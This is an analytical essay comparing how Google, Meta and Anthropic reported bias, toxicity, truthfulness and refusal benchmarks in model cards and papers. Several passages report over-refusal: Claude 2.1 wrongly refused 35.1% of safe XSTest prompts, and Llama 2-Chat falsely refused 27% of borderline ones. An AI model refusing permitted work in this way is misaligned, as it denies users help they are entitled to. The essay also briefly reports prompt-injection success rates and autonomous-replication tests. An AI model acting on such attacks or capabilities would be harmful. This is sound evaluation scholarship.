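Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appeared in November. According to the blog thezvi, the card and the safety results arrived with the model this time. The card gives five safety results, all as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Measure | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Text safety | −10.4% |
| Multilingual safety | +0.2% ("non-egregious") |
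| Image safety | +3.1% ("non-egregious") |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% ("non-egregious") |

Google described these as absolute percentage changes. If that means percentage points, the 10.4-point fall in the first row implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policies on at least 10.4% of the prompts in the new test. The new model's rate could still be anywhere from zero to nearly 90%. This improvement also can't be added to the 0.9% from the previous report to estimate the progress since Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Google again changed the tests and warned against comparisons with earlier cards.

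The last row doesn't make clear whether an increase is good or bad. Its name suggests that an increase is bad, but its description, a measure of the model's ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe, suggests that it is good. The label "non-egregious", which Google otherwise used for results that got worse, suggests that this one did too. Google marked improvements in green and regressions in red, so readers have to rely on a colour that is lost when the text is copied.

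To test truthfulness, Google used SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that its researchers selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA and in some cases modified. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) explains that the original contained incorrect reference answers. The researchers also improved the instructions for the automatic grader. Models answer without tools such as web search, so the test measures what they learned in training.

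Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29.3% and 34.9% for the other two models in its table. Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, cited the result as evidence of great progress on factual accuracy. A count that includes only the original SimpleQA would miss this result and wrongly suggest that Google had published nothing on the model's factual accuracy.

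However, the score cannot be compared with the figures in OpenAI's system cards, because the questions and grader were revised. It also comes without the hallucination rate that OpenAI reported alongside accuracy. Like SimpleQA, the test is not a substitute for TruthfulQA. One company derived it from another company's test, so neither the launch post nor the safety section of the model card gave a truthfulness result for Google's flagship on a university benchmark.

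Google reported general ability differently from safety. The table with the SimpleQA Verified scores gives absolute results on public tests, including 91.8% on a multilingual version of MMLU, alongside those of other models, so a customer could use it to choose between companies. The safety table compares Gemini 3 Pro only with the model it replaced.

The table below summarizes selected results from the release documents.

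| Model and date | Test | Form in which Google or DeepMind used it | Score (comparison model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | RealToxicityPrompts | 25 continuations per prompt, grouped by the toxicity of the prompt | Chart only |
| | Winogender | Accuracy, with and without stereotypes | Chart only |
| | TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | Significantly above guessing |
| LaMDA, January 2022 | Safety metric (company-built) | Crowdworkers' labels | Below human level |
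| Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | BBQ | Average bias score | "Close to zero" |
| | Winogender | One statement covering most of the bias sets | Accuracy close to 99% |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | Mean toxicity on non-toxic prompts, during pre-training | Around 6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, 2024 | BBQ | Accuracy, ambiguous and disambiguated | 85.99% and 86.94% (Gemma 1.1 7B: 86.06% and 85.08%) |
| | Winogender | Accuracy | 77.22% (Gemma 1.1 7B: 57.64%) |
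| | TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 51.60% (Gemma 1.1 7B: 45.34%) |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | Average toxicity | 8.84 (Gemma 1.1 7B: 8.04) |
| | CrowS-Pairs and ToxiGen | "Top-1"; average toxicity | 36.67 and 38.42 (Gemma 1.1 7B: 49.67 and 38.75) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | WMDP | Biology and chemistry questions, average of 100 runs | Chart only: higher than earlier Gemini models |
| | Policy violations, English text (company-built) | Change from an earlier model | −0.9% (against Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
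| | BBQ, Winogender, RealToxicityPrompts | Missing from the content-safety and bias results | No score |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | SimpleQA Verified (company-built) | Short factual questions without tools | 72.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro: 54.5%) |
| | Text safety (company-built) | Change from an earlier model | −10.4% (against Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) again reports safety results as changes from an earlier model and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the method.

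## Meta from OPT to Llama 4

Meta was initially the most forthcoming of the four companies. In 2022 and 2023 it published scores on seven of the fifteen public tests, and several times included a rival's better score alongside its own. In 2024 it switched to its own measures, and its 2025 model card for Llama 4 contains no safety scores. Unlike OpenAI and Google's Gemini team, Meta let outsiders download the weights of most of these models.

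### OPT and Galactica

Meta built OPT to match GPT-3 so that outside researchers could study such a model. Meta released versions with up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest, with 175 billion, to researchers on request. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) compares OPT-175B with GPT-3 on four public bias and toxicity datasets.

OPT did worse on CrowS-Pairs, preferring the stereotyping sentence in 69.5% of pairs, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3 and an ideal of 50%. Its combined score on StereoSet was also slightly lower than GPT-3's, at 60.0 against 60.8, because its language ability was weaker. Its stereotype score was slightly closer to the ideal (59.9 against 60.8).

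For RealToxicityPrompts, Zhang and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, as in the original method, but averaged the toxicity scores instead of using the highest. OPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Zhang and colleagues suspected the cause was the unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT's training data. The same data may have helped OPT on the fourth dataset, ETHOS, which tests whether a model recognises racist and sexist statements. With several examples in the prompt and three possible answers, OPT scored 0.812 and GPT-3 scored 0.672, where 1 is perfect.

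Zhang and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. They accessed GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, which may have included safety controls that the original model lacked. They still concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment".

Six months later Meta published *Galactica* (2022), on a model trained on scientific papers and reference material. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters, scored 60.5% on CrowS-Pairs and 65.6 on StereoSet's combined measure, both better than GPT-3 and OPT. It also wrote less toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts. Meta attributed the CrowS-Pairs result to the scarcity of stereotypes in scientific writing. It also reported that Galactica did worse than GPT-3 on stereotypes about age and sexual orientation.

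*Galactica* also reports scores on the multiple-choice MC1 version of TruthfulQA. The 120-billion-parameter Galactica model answered 26% of the questions correctly and OPT-175B answered 21%, a score not included in the OPT paper. Meta called the absolute performance low and took it as a sign that careful selection of training data doesn't solve the problem.

Meta's papers give different names for the OpenAI model they used for comparison. *Galactica* labels its OpenAI column "text-davinci-002", a later model than the original GPT-3. But all nine CrowS-Pairs category scores in that column match, to the decimal, those the OPT paper reports for the model it calls GPT-3 Davinci, and the StereoSet scores match too. Meta therefore seems to have copied the numbers from one paper to the next, and at least one of the labels is probably wrong or imprecise. Because OpenAI had given its later models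 further training, readers can't be sure whether Meta was comparing similarly trained models.

### LLaMA

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, used four of the fifteen tests: CrowS-Pairs, RealToxicityPrompts, TruthfulQA and Winogender. They dropped StereoSet, on which OPT had trailed slightly and Galactica had led. On CrowS-Pairs, where a higher score means more stereotyping, they reported that LLaMA compared "slightly favorably" with GPT-3 and OPT on average. The category scores in the three papers are less favourable to LLaMA.

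| CrowS-Pairs category | GPT-3 | OPT 175B | Galactica 120B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 64.7 | 68.6 | 59.9 | 57.0 |
| Gender | 62.6 | 65.7 | 51.9 | 70.6 |
| Socioeconomic status | 73.8 | 76.2 | 65.7 | 71.5 |
| Nationality | 61.6 | 62.9 | 51.6 | 64.2 |
| Religion | 73.3 | 68.6 | 67.6 | 79.0 |
| Age | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| Sexual orientation | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
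| Physical appearance | 74.6 | 76.2 | 58.7 | 77.8 |
| Disability | 76.7 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Overall, as printed | 67.2 | 69.5 | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| Mean of the nine categories, calculated | 69.8 | 71.3 | 63.2 | 70.9 |

LLaMA was worse than GPT-3 in six of the nine categories but had a better overall score. If each category counted equally, LLaMA would do worse overall, scoring 70.9 to GPT-3's 69.8, so the published average presumably counts every sentence pair equally. That gives more weight to large categories such as race, where LLaMA did unusually well. Both averages are defensible. Touvron and colleagues published the whole table and singled out religion, age and gender as weak points.

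Meta scored LLaMA on RealToxicityPrompts in yet another way. The model wrote only one continuation for each of about 100,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and Meta averaged the toxicity scores. The largest model scored 0.128, and 0.141 when the prompt asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation, although the same request lowered toxicity in the three smaller models. Meta called the scores comparable with the 0.087 that others had published for DeepMind's Chinchilla, while noting that the methods differed. That description is generous, since LLaMA's 0.128 is about 47% higher.

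On Winogender, the largest LLaMA model linked 77.5% of pronouns to the right person. Its accuracy was 72.1% for male pronouns, but 63.3% for male pronouns in the "gotcha" sentences, which contradict a stereotype. Meta wrote that this clearly showed societal bias, but did not report scores for competing models.

LLaMA's best result was on TruthfulQA, where the largest model gave truthful and informative answers to 53% of the questions, against 25% for GPT-3. Meta took the GPT-3 figure from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which InstructGPT scored 68.9% with the same type of prompt. GPT-3 was the fairer comparison, because neither it nor LLaMA was trained with human feedback. Still, a reader who saw only LLaMA's table could miss how far Meta was behind OpenAI's best published score.

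### Llama 2 before and after chat training

Five months later, Meta released Llama 2 in two versions. The pretrained model continues text, while Llama 2-Chat was trained further with human feedback to answer users helpfully and safely. *Llama 2* (2023) keeps TruthfulQA from the previous paper, drops the other three tests, and adds ToxiGen for toxicity and BOLD for bias.

Meta adapted ToxiGen by giving the models prompts from a cleaned version of the dataset and using a classifier to count the toxic continuations. For TruthfulQA, it reported the percentage of written answers that were both truthful and informative.

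| Model | TruthfulQA, pretrained | TruthfulQA, chat | ToxiGen, pretrained | ToxiGen, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.29% | 57.04% | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.86% | 62.18% | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 34B | 43.45% | 67.20% | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.18% | 64.14% | 24.60% | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT | – | 78.46% | – | 0.20% |

The pretrained 70B model produced toxic text for about a quarter of the ToxiGen prompts, and the chat version for about one in 10,000. Among all the pretrained models in Meta's comparison, including those from other developers, the rate ranged only from 14.53% to 26.10%. Chat training therefore changed the rate far more than the choice of developer did. A single ToxiGen score in a release document is of little use unless readers know whether it came from the pretrained or the chat version. Google's toxicity results for Gemini 1.0 had the same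 problem, because Google measured them before the final stages of training.

Chat training also changed which size of Llama 2 was most truthful, from 70B among the pretrained models to 34B among the chat models. All the chat models were well behind ChatGPT, with the 70B version trailing by 14 points. Meta included this unfavorable comparison in its main table. It also wrote that pretrained Llama 2 "does not outperform other models on toxicity metrics", and speculated that light filtering of the training data was responsible.

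Meta's account of progress since LLaMA is less balanced. For the 7B model, Meta highlighted a 21.37% increase in TruthfulQA score and a 7.61% fall in toxicity, which are relative changes equal to 5.9 and 1.8 percentage points. At 13B the TruthfulQA score barely changed, from 41.74% to 41.86%, and the new 34B model scored slightly lower than the old 33B one. Toxicity rose in the 13B and 70B models, as Meta acknowledged in the paragraph that reported the 7B results.

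The older models' scores had also changed. In February, Meta reported a TruthfulQA score of 53% for LLaMA 65B. In the Llama 2 paper in July, the same model scored 48.71%, just below pretrained Llama 2 70B at 50.18%. Meta used similar prompts and trained grading models both times, but the examples in the prompt, the sampling or the graders may have differed. The older model's score fell by about 4 points between the papers, nearly three times the 1.5-point gain from one generation to the next. Pretrained models' scores can therefore support a claim of progress only if Meta tested the models together, as it did in July.

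For BOLD, Meta used a program to rate the sentiment of each Wikipedia opening and its continuation together, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Meta reported that chat training made the models more positive about many groups, but the useful measure of bias is the difference between groups. That difference shrank in the 70B model, whose average scores for four American ethnic groups ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 before chat training and from 0.40 to 0.51 afterwards. ChatGPT's scores were lower but closer together, from 0.15 to 0.19.

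A rise in positivity isn't always an improvement. In the political results for the 13B model, chat training raised the average sentiment about fascism from −0.17 to 0.16, but the sentiment score doesn't distinguish praise for fascism from a description of it in pleasanter words. Meta acknowledged such limits and noted that BOLD's openings are only six to nine words long.

### From public tests to violation and refusal rates

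Meta also ran two tests of its own on Llama 2-Chat. The first measured the *violation rate*, the share of responses that break the developer's safety rules. Meta collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts (1,351 single questions and 623 conversations of several turns). Three people rated each response from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and a response counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2.

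Meta reported that Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was comparable to or lower than that of every other model it tested, including ChatGPT. This was better than its 14-point deficit on TruthfulQA, but Meta had written the prompts and guidelines for the violation test. It cautioned that both, along with the raters' subjective judgments, affected the results.

A low violation rate may also mean that a model gives very short answers. Falcon, an open model from another developer, had about the same rate as one of the Llama 2 models, but Meta found that Falcon's answers were usually only one or two sentences long and less helpful.

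Meta guarded against this problem by measuring the *false refusal rate*, the share of legitimate requests that a model wrongly refuses because of irrelevant safety concerns. It didn't count refusals made for good reasons, such as when a question was about events after the model's training data ended. Meta trained a classifier to recognise refusals and ran it on responses to two sets of harmless prompts: its ordinary helpfulness set and 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet.

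Meta trained versions of the model with different amounts of safety data. The version trained with the full amount falsely refused about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts and 27% of the borderline ones. The version trained without any safety data falsely refused 15% of the borderline prompts. A developer could truthfully report either 0.05% or 27% for the same model, so a false refusal rate means little unless the document explains how hard the prompts were.

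*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) drops TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and BOLD, and instead reports violation and false refusal rates on Meta's own private prompts. OpenAI paired StrongREJECT with XSTest for the same purpose, but the prompts in those two tests were public.

In the Llama 2 paper, Meta had explained its doubts about public tests. It wrote that most were designed for pretrained models and that they may not cover adversarial prompts or every demographic group. It added that they usually consist of single prompts, whereas people have conversations with a chatbot. Meta said that only tests of the finished product could capture the effects on users, and it promised more comprehensive evaluations.

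These reasons are strongest for ToxiGen, on which every Llama 2-Chat model scored 0.02% or less and ChatGPT scored 0.20%, leaving little room for comparison. They are weaker for TruthfulQA, on which Meta's best chat model still trailed ChatGPT by 11 points. A model's violation rate also doesn't measure whether it repeats popular falsehoods. Meta could have kept the public tests and added its own, as it had done a year earlier.

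Meta published its computer security tests along with the code to run them. The first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), measures how often a model writes insecure code and how often it helps with a cyberattack. Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families suggested vulnerable code in 30% of test cases on average and complied with 53% of requests for help with attacks.

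*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. It found that 26% to 41% of these attacks succeeded against the models tested, which included Llama 3 70B and GPT-4. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, published in August 2024, a month after the Llama 3 report, evaluated Llama 3 and other leading models and studied how much Llama 3 helps human attackers. Meta reported that its publicly available protections reduced several of the risks.

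These are company-built tests, but outsiders can run them on any model, unlike the private prompts in the Llama 3 report. Meta also reported that its own models did poorly on them.

### Llama 4's model card

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card whose safety section describes what the company did but gives no results. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses corporate policy documents, reproduces the main passage. Meta wrote that it carries out "recurring red teaming exercises", in which people try to provoke harmful output, and that it uses the findings to improve its tests and training data. It paid extra attention to the risks of cyberattacks, harm to children, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

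The card has no score on any of the fifteen public tests and no violation or false refusal rate, so readers can't tell how many prompts Meta used, how often Llama 4 gave a harmful answer, or whether it was safer than Llama 3. Meta does publish capability results. The copy of the card in NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* states that Meta reports benchmark results relative to its previous models. Meta's *Llama 4* web page lists scores on tests such as MMMU, which measures reasoning about images (73.4 for the larger model and 69.4 for the smaller). The page's safety section describes protection tools.

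Meta's approach relies heavily on those tools. According to the card text in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta supplies filters such as Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, which developers "should deploy" with its models. The advice is sensible, but people who download the weights don't have to follow it. Google had published results for Gemma 2 without such filters. In Meta's favour, outsiders can test an open model themselves, and some have published scores for Llama 4. But this doesn't help on release day, and it leaves testing to people with fewer resources than Meta.

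Meta's reporting on bias declined the most, as independent counts also found. Meta published results for nine categories of stereotype for OPT and sentiment scores for dozens of groups for Llama 2, but no bias score for Llama 3 or in the Llama 4 card. Meta repeatedly published bad results early on, which doesn't fit the explanation that it was simply hiding them. But the weaknesses of the old tests don't explain why the Llama 4 card also omits the measures Meta designed to replace those tests.

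| Model and date | Test | Form in which Meta used it | Score (comparison model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B, May 2022 | CrowS-Pairs | Share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype | 69.5% (GPT-3: 67.2%) |
| | StereoSet | Combined score | 60.0 (GPT-3: 60.8) |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | Mean toxicity, 25 continuations per prompt | Chart only: higher than GPT-3 and PaLM |
| Galactica 120B, November 2022 | CrowS-Pairs | As for OPT | 60.5% (OPT: 69.5%) |
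| | StereoSet | Combined score | 65.6 (OPT: 60.0) |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | Mean toxicity, 25 continuations per prompt | Chart only: lower than the other models |
| | TruthfulQA | Multiple choice, MC1 | 26% (OPT: 21%) |
| LLaMA 65B, February 2023 | CrowS-Pairs | As for OPT | 66.6% (GPT-3: 67.2%) |
| | RealToxicityPrompts | Mean toxicity, one continuation per prompt | 0.128 |
| | Winogender | Accuracy | 77.5% |
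| | TruthfulQA | Free answers; truthful and informative | 53% (GPT-3: 25%) |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | TruthfulQA | Free answers; truthful and informative | Pretrained 50.18%, chat 64.14% (ChatGPT: 78.46%) |
| | ToxiGen | Share of continuations that are toxic | Pretrained 24.60%, chat 0.01% (ChatGPT: 0.20%) |
| | BOLD | Mean sentiment for each group | More positive after chat training for most groups |
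| Llama 3, July 2024 | TruthfulQA, ToxiGen, BOLD | Dropped | No score |
| | Violation and false refusal rates (company-built) | Private prompts | Reported for Meta's own prompts only |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | All fifteen public tests | Missing from the model card | No score |

Meta returned to long safety documents in April 2026 with its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The report first covers chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, then content safety and the model's behaviour.

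## Anthropic from its first assistant papers to Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic reported results on TruthfulQA, RealToxicityPrompts and a shortened version of BBQ in research papers of 2021 and 2022, before it had released a model to the public. It then published an account of how BBQ results had misled its own staff. In the model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, it kept only BBQ of these three and added WildChat and XSTest.

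### The first assistant papers

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues set out to build an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. In tests on models with up to 52 billion parameters, they placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's question. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. They also trained models to behave as if the conversations were there, a method they called context distillation.

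On the MC1 version of TruthfulQA, Anthropic's largest models did slightly better with the distilled conversations than without them, and accuracy seemed to rise with size, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues had found. An earlier version of the paper had mistakenly used a non-standard form of the test. TruthfulQA's creators noticed the error, which they could hardly have done if the test had been private, and Anthropic corrected the results.

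Askell and colleagues also wrote that the way an evaluator compares answers barely changed the trends but greatly changed the absolute scores. The standard method picks the answer the model gives the highest probability. They added a second method, which picks the answer whose probability after the question is highest relative to its probability without the question. Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.010 after the question and 0.005 without it, and answer B has 0.002 and 0.0001. The standard method picks A. The second method picks B, because the question made B 20 times as likely and A only twice as likely.

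They also found that showing a model examples from TruthfulQA raised its score much more than their 14 conversations did. They concluded that the weakness TruthfulQA exposes is not hard to solve on its own. Lin and colleagues, however, had intended the test for models that see no such examples.

For RealToxicityPrompts, the team drew 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts and averaged the toxicity of the continuations. Instead of Google's Perspective service, they used an open-source detector, which can't change without notice but gives scores that don't match the original ones. Without intervention, larger models wrote more toxic text after both kinds of prompt. The 14 conversations reduced toxicity, and after toxic prompts they reduced it more in larger models.

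In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) described a similar training method. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies in some conversations, and in others tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. A preference model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Because of this conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, developers later had to test both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones.

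Human feedback raised the larger models' accuracy on MC1, and the gain grew with model size. Bai and colleagues also plotted scores with 50 example questions in the prompt, to show that the models could still improve considerably. They did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest. Anthropic's gains can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic's results appear in a chart and InstructGPT had generated its own answers.

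All three of their bias measurements had problems. In the first, the models completed sentences about racial and religious groups, and software rated the sentiment. Human feedback made the models more positive about every group, but the researchers found it harder to say whether the differences between groups had changed. They also doubted the software, which gave a score near zero to a neutral sentence about an atheist who valued rational thought.

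The second resembled the occupation probe that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, with openings such as "The CEO was a". After training with human feedback, the models were more than ten times less likely to continue with a gendered word, so comparing male and female words would have measured mostly noise. The researchers reworded the sentences and found that the trained models' gender biases closely tracked those of the underlying models. A probe that works on a model that only continues text may therefore need to be redesigned for a chatbot.

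The third was BBQ-Lite, a simplified version of BBQ from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. Its score is roughly the share of a model's uses of a term that are negative, and 0.5 counts as unbiased. None of the models looked particularly biased, even those with no safety training. Bai and colleagues concluded that the measurement was probably at fault and that they could not draw meaningful conclusions from the results. OpenAI had been less cautious a month earlier, when it relied on a flawed entropy score to announce that human feedback did not improve bias.

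### A bias score of zero

In February 2023 Anthropic's researchers used the full version of BBQ to study whether models avoid harmful answers when instructed to, and found that this ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, it noted that BBQ performance had improved since Claude 1.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described the work of running BBQ. The company found no working public code for the test that it could use unmodified. One of its best engineers spent an uninterrupted week implementing and testing BBQ, and comparing it with several similar tests took months. Anthropic had also found a bug in BBQ-Lite. The bug might explain the puzzling results of 2022, though Anthropic did not connect the two.

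Interpreting the results was the more serious problem. Some of Anthropic's models had a bias score of 0 on BBQ, and the staff were optimistic that they had made progress. One of BBQ's main developers, who by then worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions. The models were not answering them, and Anthropic called the results "technically unbiased" but completely useless.

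A model that declines to answer nearly every question can still get a bias score of zero, because the score measures only the balance between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. Its low accuracy on disambiguated questions would reveal the problem.

Anthropic's post did not specify which models had produced the zeros, so it is unclear whether the problem affected the improvement announced for Claude 2. The mistake could easily have reached a release document. Anthropic caught it because it employed someone who had built the test. Two months after the post, Google published a near-zero bias score for Gemini 1.0 without the accuracies needed to rule out the same problem.

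Anthropic criticised comparisons between companies more broadly. It found that changes as small as replacing "(A)" with "(1)" could shift accuracy on MMLU by about 5%, and that developers ran the test in different ways. It also objected to HELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers run on many companies' models. Anthropic considered the results misleading because HELM did not use the conversation format Claude was trained on. Among other remedies, it proposed a public "AI safety leaderboard" modelled on the US government's tests of face-recognition software.

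### BBQ in the Claude 3 card

The Claude 3 model card, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024), covers Haiku, Sonnet and the most capable model, Opus. It explains how to avoid the previous year's mistake. Anthropic wrote that a bias score is reliable only if the model is also accurate enough on disambiguated questions, because high accuracy there shows that the model isn't getting a low score by refusing to answer. Anthropic reported that Opus had the highest accuracy on disambiguated questions and the lowest bias score on ambiguous ones.

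These results are a more complete pair than Google gave for Gemini 1.0 or Gemma 2. However, the BBQ results appear only in a chart, and Anthropic did not state how high the accuracy has to be. "Lowest" is also ambiguous, because the scale runs from −1 to 1 and a model that leans strongly against stereotypes would score near −1. Anthropic presumably meant the score closest to zero.

The card compares the models' BBQ results only with those of earlier Claude models, but its main table of general ability includes OpenAI's and Google's models. On MMLU, Opus scored 86.8% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, a gap far smaller than the 5% difference that Anthropic had attributed to formatting. A customer could therefore compare companies on ability, with some risk of being misled, but not on bias. Anthropic had recommended a public safety leaderboard five months earlier, but its own card did not include a comparison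 of that kind.

### WildChat, XSTest and over-refusal

Anthropic wanted Claude 3 to refuse fewer harmless requests than Claude 2 had, and tested this with two public datasets. One was WildChat, from which it used both toxic and non-toxic conversations. A good model should refuse many of the toxic requests and few of the others. Because WildChat has no scoring rule, Anthropic had another model decide which replies were refusals. Anthropic reported that the Claude 3 models refused harmless prompts much less often while still recognising real harm, but gave the rates only in a chart.

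On XSTest, Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of the safe prompts and Claude 3 Opus 9%. Anthropic described the test as approximately 200 harmless prompts. The version that Röttger and colleagues describe has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so Anthropic may have used a subset or an earlier edition. Anthropic reported no result on the unsafe prompts, and neither did OpenAI later for o1-preview, but the toxic half of WildChat also tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

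Anthropic graded refusals with a language model and a search for typical refusal phrases, both of which can misjudge partial refusals. OpenAI's later XSTest score for GPT-4o implies a refusal rate of 7.6%, close to Opus's 9%, but the graders and possibly the prompts differed, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the two models. The drop from 35.1% to 9% is too large for the choice of grader to explain easily, if Anthropic used the same one for both models.

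### Anthropic's own tests

**Refusals.** Anthropic supplemented the public sets of harmless requests with a private set of queries, based on customer feedback, that Claude 2.1 had tended to refuse. Such a set favours newer models, as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks do. The XSTest result independently supports the claim of progress, since its prompts were not selected for Claude 2.1's failures.

**Factual accuracy.** The Claude 3 card contains no TruthfulQA score. Anthropic instead used three sets of questions that it had written or assembled itself:

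- *100Q Hard* has 100 obscure questions, such as how the Berkeley Bowl got its name. Anthropic chose them partly because they tempted the Claude 2 models into dubious answers.
- *Multi-factual* has questions with several parts on one topic, which Anthropic derived from articles.
- *Easy-Medium QA* has about 60 simpler questions. All the models got nearly all of them right, and Anthropic used the set to check that they weren't declining questions they could answer.

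For each set, Anthropic measured how often the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or admitted that it didn't know. Like the two rates OpenAI reports for SimpleQA, these rates distinguish a model that admits ignorance from one that guesses.

Opus answered 46.5% of the 100Q Hard questions correctly, almost twice as many as Claude 2.1, and gave significantly fewer wrong answers. On Multi-factual, it answered 62.8% correctly, compared with 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and gave about half as many wrong answers. The 100Q Hard comparison favours Opus because Anthropic chose questions that would be difficult for Claude 2.1. Multi-factual is stronger evidence because Anthropic described no such selection.

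Like SimpleQA, these sets don't test whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, so they can't replace TruthfulQA. Outsiders could not repeat the test because they had only the few sample questions that Anthropic printed in the card.

**Discrimination.** In December 2023, Anthropic (2023) introduced a test of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job or grant a visa. A language model wrote the scenarios, and Anthropic varied only the age, gender and race of the person in them. In the Claude 3 card, Anthropic compared the log-odds of a "yes" answer for different groups. The score is the difference in log-odds between two groups, so zero means equal treatment. If the model answers yes 80% of the time for one group and 75% for another, the odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, and the score is ln 4 − ln 3, or about 0.29.

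Opus and Sonnet scored about the same as Claude 2.1, so Anthropic reported no clear progress on this measure. The test is closer than BBQ to decisions that a company might delegate to a model. The model also has to decide each case, which avoids BBQ's main weakness. But BBQ covers more kinds of stereotype, such as those about nationality and religion, so there was good reason to report both.

**Harmful images and text.** Anthropic's staff held conversations with the models about images related to fraud, weapons, extremism and other prohibited subjects. Opus, the more capable model, responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts (97.9%) and Sonnet to 375 (99.2%), a difference that could easily be chance. The judges applied Anthropic's own usage policy, so the percentages show how well the models followed the company's rules and can't be compared with other companies' results.

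### Dangerous capabilities

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy requires the company to test whether a model is capable enough to need stronger protection. For Claude 3, Anthropic tested a version of Opus that refused fewer requests, because refusals would hide what the model could do. Almost all of these tests were Anthropic's own.

| Risk | What Anthropic tested | Warning threshold | Result for Claude 3 |
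|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without human control | Five tasks, such as writing a program that spreads to undefended computers | At least half of the tasks, each with a success rate of at least 10% | Failed at least three of the five |
| Biological weapons | Whether people answer advanced questions better with the model than with Google | More than a 25% gain in accuracy | "Minor uplift" without safeguards, none with them |
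| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting software flaws, in six classes of task | One success in five attempts in at least two classes, and experts concerned by the transcripts | Below the threshold; 30% on one task, with substantial hints |

The thresholds, which Anthropic set before it published the results, show what it would have counted as a warning. But Anthropic published few of the scores. For example, it described the biological uplift as minor without giving a figure.

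Anthropic also ran four public sets of multiple-choice questions on medicine and biology. Opus did up to about 10% better on them than Claude 2.1, but worse in two cases. Anthropic took this as a sign that its testers might not have drawn out everything the model could do. The public sets thus served as a check on the private ones, though no threshold depended on them. The card includes neither WMDP nor Cybench, the public tests that matter most here, which both date from the same year as the card.

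### Addenda in place of cards

While Claude 2 was its latest model, Anthropic promised in *Model reporting and information sharing* to publish model cards with all future releases. Whether it kept that promise depends on whether additions to existing cards count. For Claude 2.1, Anthropic wrote only an appendix to the Claude 2 card, with a few updated honesty tests, because the underlying model was not new. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an addendum on 20 June 2024, and an upgraded version shared another with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 22 October.

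Anthropic justified the June addendum by calling Claude 3.5 Sonnet an evolution of the Claude 3 family. But it also reported that the new model beat Claude 3 Opus, its previous best, on every reasoning, coding and question-answering benchmark in the comparison. Since the new model was more capable by those measures, the case for a full new set of safety results was at least as strong as it had been for Opus.

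Addenda also make dropped tests harder to count. If an addendum omits a test, the developer may have dropped it or may regard the result in the original card as still valid. But the older score describes a different model, and behaviour can vary within a family. For example, Claude 3 Opus wrongly refused significantly fewer of XSTest's safe prompts than the other Claude 3 models did.

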